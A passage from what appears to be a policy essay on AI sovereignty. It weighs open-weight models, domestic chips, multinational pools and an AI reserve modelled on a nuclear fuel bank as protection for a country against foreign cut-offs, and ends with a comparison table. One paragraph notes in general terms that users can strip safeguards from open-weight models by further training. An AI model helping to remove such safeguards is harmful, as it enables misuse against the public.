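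Few poor countries could afford many shares. Bostrom measures inequality of ownership with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Open investment would therefore be slightly less unequal than nationalisation, but still extremely unequal. Charities or governments could buy shares for people who cannot afford them. R would also have to stop its ministers from owning shares personally, or they might hesitate to regulate the company.

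### Copies that nobody can recall

An open-weight release gives R the model itself, which neither votes nor shares do. R keeps its copy whatever happens abroad, and can test it, adapt it and refuse updates. However, R has no say in whether the publisher releases another model or on what terms.

Some publishers have become more restrictive, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese news report. Meta published its Llama models but kept Muse Spark closed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model. Companies also tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. R would keep the copy it already has, but a local start-up might not be able to build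 a business on the next model.

Open-weight models are currently not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Estimates from September were slightly longer, at 4.4 months from Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, and four months from Epoch AI (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

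The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where R may most need a recent model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If publishers stopped releasing weights, R's copy would fall further behind. A model three months behind today would be fifteen months behind in a year.

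The best open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the chips would cost about $2.6 million, plus networking and electricity. Most governments could afford that for a few essential offices, but serving a whole population would cost far more. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A country with a single server is therefore further behind than Raschka's figure of 93 days.

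A public institution could reduce the risk that updates stop. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, points to Apertus, a model for which two Swiss universities published the weights, training data and methods. Another country with enough chips and engineers could continue developing it if the universities stopped. Stauffacher wants development banks to pay for building and maintaining such models. This would give R a more dependable source of new versions than a company that may change its business plan, though probably not of the most capable models.

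### Chips on the recipient's soil

R needs its own chips to use an open-weight model without depending on a foreign operator. In an emergency, R could take over a foreign company's data centre on its territory, but it would still need staff who could run the machines and a model that didn't require the owner's permission.

Chips that R owns would keep working after a foreign government banned new sales, though not forever. Suppose R needs 1,000 chips for its hospitals, courts and tax offices, and owns 1,500. If 15% fail each year and R can't replace them, it will have 1,275 after one year, 1,084 after two and 921 after three. The June cut-off lasted less than three weeks, while this reserve would last about two and a half years, which may be long enough to find another supplier or rebuild a simpler system.

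Domestic data centres are vulnerable too, since R's power grid may fail more often than a foreign cloud and an enemy can attack the building. Stauffacher, whose paper was drafted with help from Anthropic's Claude, reports that attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf in 2026 on the grounds that they supported one side's military operations, and that this disrupted banking, payments and transport in uninvolved neighbouring countries. He concludes that countries need sovereign, regional and distributed infrastructure. For R, that might mean a small data centre at home and another in a friendly neighbour, each with a copy of the same model.

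### Pooling without a leading state

Countries that can't build a frontier model alone might be able to build one together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind without it. They recommend that these countries pool computing power, specialised data and the early stages of training, then concentrate on a few promising lines of research. The countries could also specialise in reliable AI for industries that need control over their tools.

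Two figures make the idea more plausible. Martinet and colleagues put the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%. That would be about 1 million H100 equivalents, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025. But this computing power is spread across many owners and already has other users, and the EU would have to buy many more chips to keep up. The blueprint also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them now work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

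A pool would protect its members from a cut-off of American models, though not of American chips. The pool could also cut countries off itself. CERN, the European physics laboratory that many of these proposals take as a model, ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. A poor country without chips or money to contribute might just exchange an American supplier for a European one. It would be safer if the founding agreement gave each member a copy of the weights, or at least a fixed share of the computing power that the others couldn't take away.

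The Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues proposed in 2023 would pay more attention to such countries. It could negotiate fair prices, adapt models to neglected languages and help to build infrastructure and skills. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that a neutral coalition with advanced AI could make it less dangerous for any one state to fall behind in a race. How well the Collaborative would protect R depends on whether it builds models or only buys access to them. If it buys access from American companies, the US government could cut off all its members at once.

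The nuclear fuel bank that Ho and colleagues cite as a precedent suggests a way around this problem. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has stored low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country that meets the agency's inspection rules can buy some if its normal supply fails, for example because of a political dispute. An AI version could hold spare computing capacity and a recent model, and run the model for any country that had kept to its agreement but lost its supplier. A company would have to deposit the weights in advance, which its government might forbid. An open-weight model would avoid that problem, and even a year-old one would be enough to keep R's courts open.

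Guarantees from the leading states would be simpler than a deposit in a third country, if they worked. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 to establish "enforceable guarantees" of safe and durable access to computing power, data, models and platforms. But such guarantees would be hard to enforce against the United States, the G7 member most able to cut others off. If a guarantee were broken, recipients could still use a deposit in a third country while they disputed the breach.

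### The danger of access that nobody can stop

The features that protect R from a cut-off would equally protect a criminal group or a hostile government. Arguello's *The Blind Spot in AI Governance* describes open-weight models as "sovereign tools" without kill switches, which malicious actors could turn into weapons. If someone discovers a dangerous capability after thousands of people have downloaded a model, a leading state can only warn potential victims and try to strengthen their defences.

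Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* why the usual precautions don't work well for open-weight models. The developer can't see how people use their copies. Users can remove safeguards with a little further training, and a skilled team can share its altered version with people who couldn't have made it. If the developer publishes a correction for a flaw, some users will never install it. The framework comes from the research organisation Concordia AI and the company Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and therefore has an interest in showing that it can do so responsibly. Despite that interest, the framework recommends stricter limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones with the same capabilities.

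This objection is strongest for a model that can do serious harm and is clearly better than anything already available. A new open-weight model that only matches what people can already download adds little danger. Running and altering the largest models also takes money and expertise, which for now prevents some criminals from using them. But Tse and colleagues warn that small risks from several releases can add up to a large one.

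Defenders need open-weight models too. According to a RedMonk analysis reported by @IT, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to use closed frontier models during a cyberattack, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used an open-weight GLM model instead. A country that can run its own model is similarly less likely to be without help during an attack. This case doesn't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, since attackers can use the same model.

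One way to favour defenders is to give them access to a model before attackers can get it. Z.AI let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Suppose, for illustration, that software makers need four months to fix most of the flaws a new model can find. If the weights come out after six months, attackers who download them will find few of those flaws left. If they come out after two months, many will still be there because software makers won't have had time to fix them. R benefits only if its own security team gets early access, or if somebody else checks the software that R relies on. A sharing agreement could guarantee early access for R's team.

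Developers could also share models that never learned the most dangerous skills. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because a user can't switch on a capability the model lacks. A user can still give the model dangerous information to work with, however. Filtering suits models for translation, teaching or tax administration better than models for cyber-defence, which would struggle to find security flaws if they were trained without material about them.

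Dennis and colleagues likewise favour starting with low-risk forms of sharing. Sharing money adds little direct danger, while access through an API needs rules against misuse. Sharing the resources to develop AI does the most for a country's technological self-determination but raises greater concerns about spreading dangerous technology. R could therefore receive permanent copies of modest models now, and use more dangerous ones through a service that an independent panel could suspend. Its tax office could keep using the modest models during a political dispute, but its cyber-defence agency would still need outside permission to use the more dangerous ones.

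Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine sharing and safety in one agreement. It has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The third pillar could make leading states more willing to provide the first two. It could also give them an excuse to stop sharing, unless the agreement lists the dangerous capabilities in advance or an outside body decides which capabilities count as dangerous.

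The workshop behind the framework produced more specific ideas. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends shared public infrastructure with open models, datasets in many languages and computing credits. It also suggests coalitions of countries with the same needs, and patent pools like those that made some medicines cheaper. Patent pools would probably help less with AI. A generic drug maker with a patent licence can usually work out how to make the pill, but a country with a licence to a company's AI patents still wouldn't have the model's weights. Public infrastructure would do more to prevent a cut-off, especially if each country could keep its own copy of the models.

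This table compares the main arrangements from R's point of view, assuming R belongs to the middle-power pool but not to Intelsat for AGI.

| Arrangement | Who can stop it? | What does R keep? | What say does R have? | What danger does wider access add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API contract | The company, its cloud provider or their government | Its own records | None, except to leave | Fairly low if the company monitors use |
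| Intelsat for AGI | Two-thirds of the votes can exclude R; founders can shut down data centres | Profits already paid | Little or none | Fairly low for restricted API access |
| Open global investment | The company or its government can stop the service; the government may also freeze R's shares | Its shares, unless the government freezes them | Votes that depend on its shares, but no right to service | Little from the shares themselves |
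| Open-weight model on R's own chips | Nobody abroad can stop the copy; publishers can stop new versions, and governments can block new chips | A working model until too many chips fail | Full control of its copy, none over the next model | High if the model has dangerous capabilities |
| Foreign-run data centre in R | The operator or its government | The building, and perhaps the chips | R can regulate it | Fairly low if the operator monitors use |
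| Middle-power pool | The other members, or the states that control chip supplies | A copy of the model or some computing power, if the agreement says so | A vote | Moderate, since more places hold the weights |
| AI reserve modelled on the fuel bank | The body that runs it, or its host country | Temporary service after a cut-off | A hearing, if the rules provide one | Fairly low if the reserve keeps the weights |
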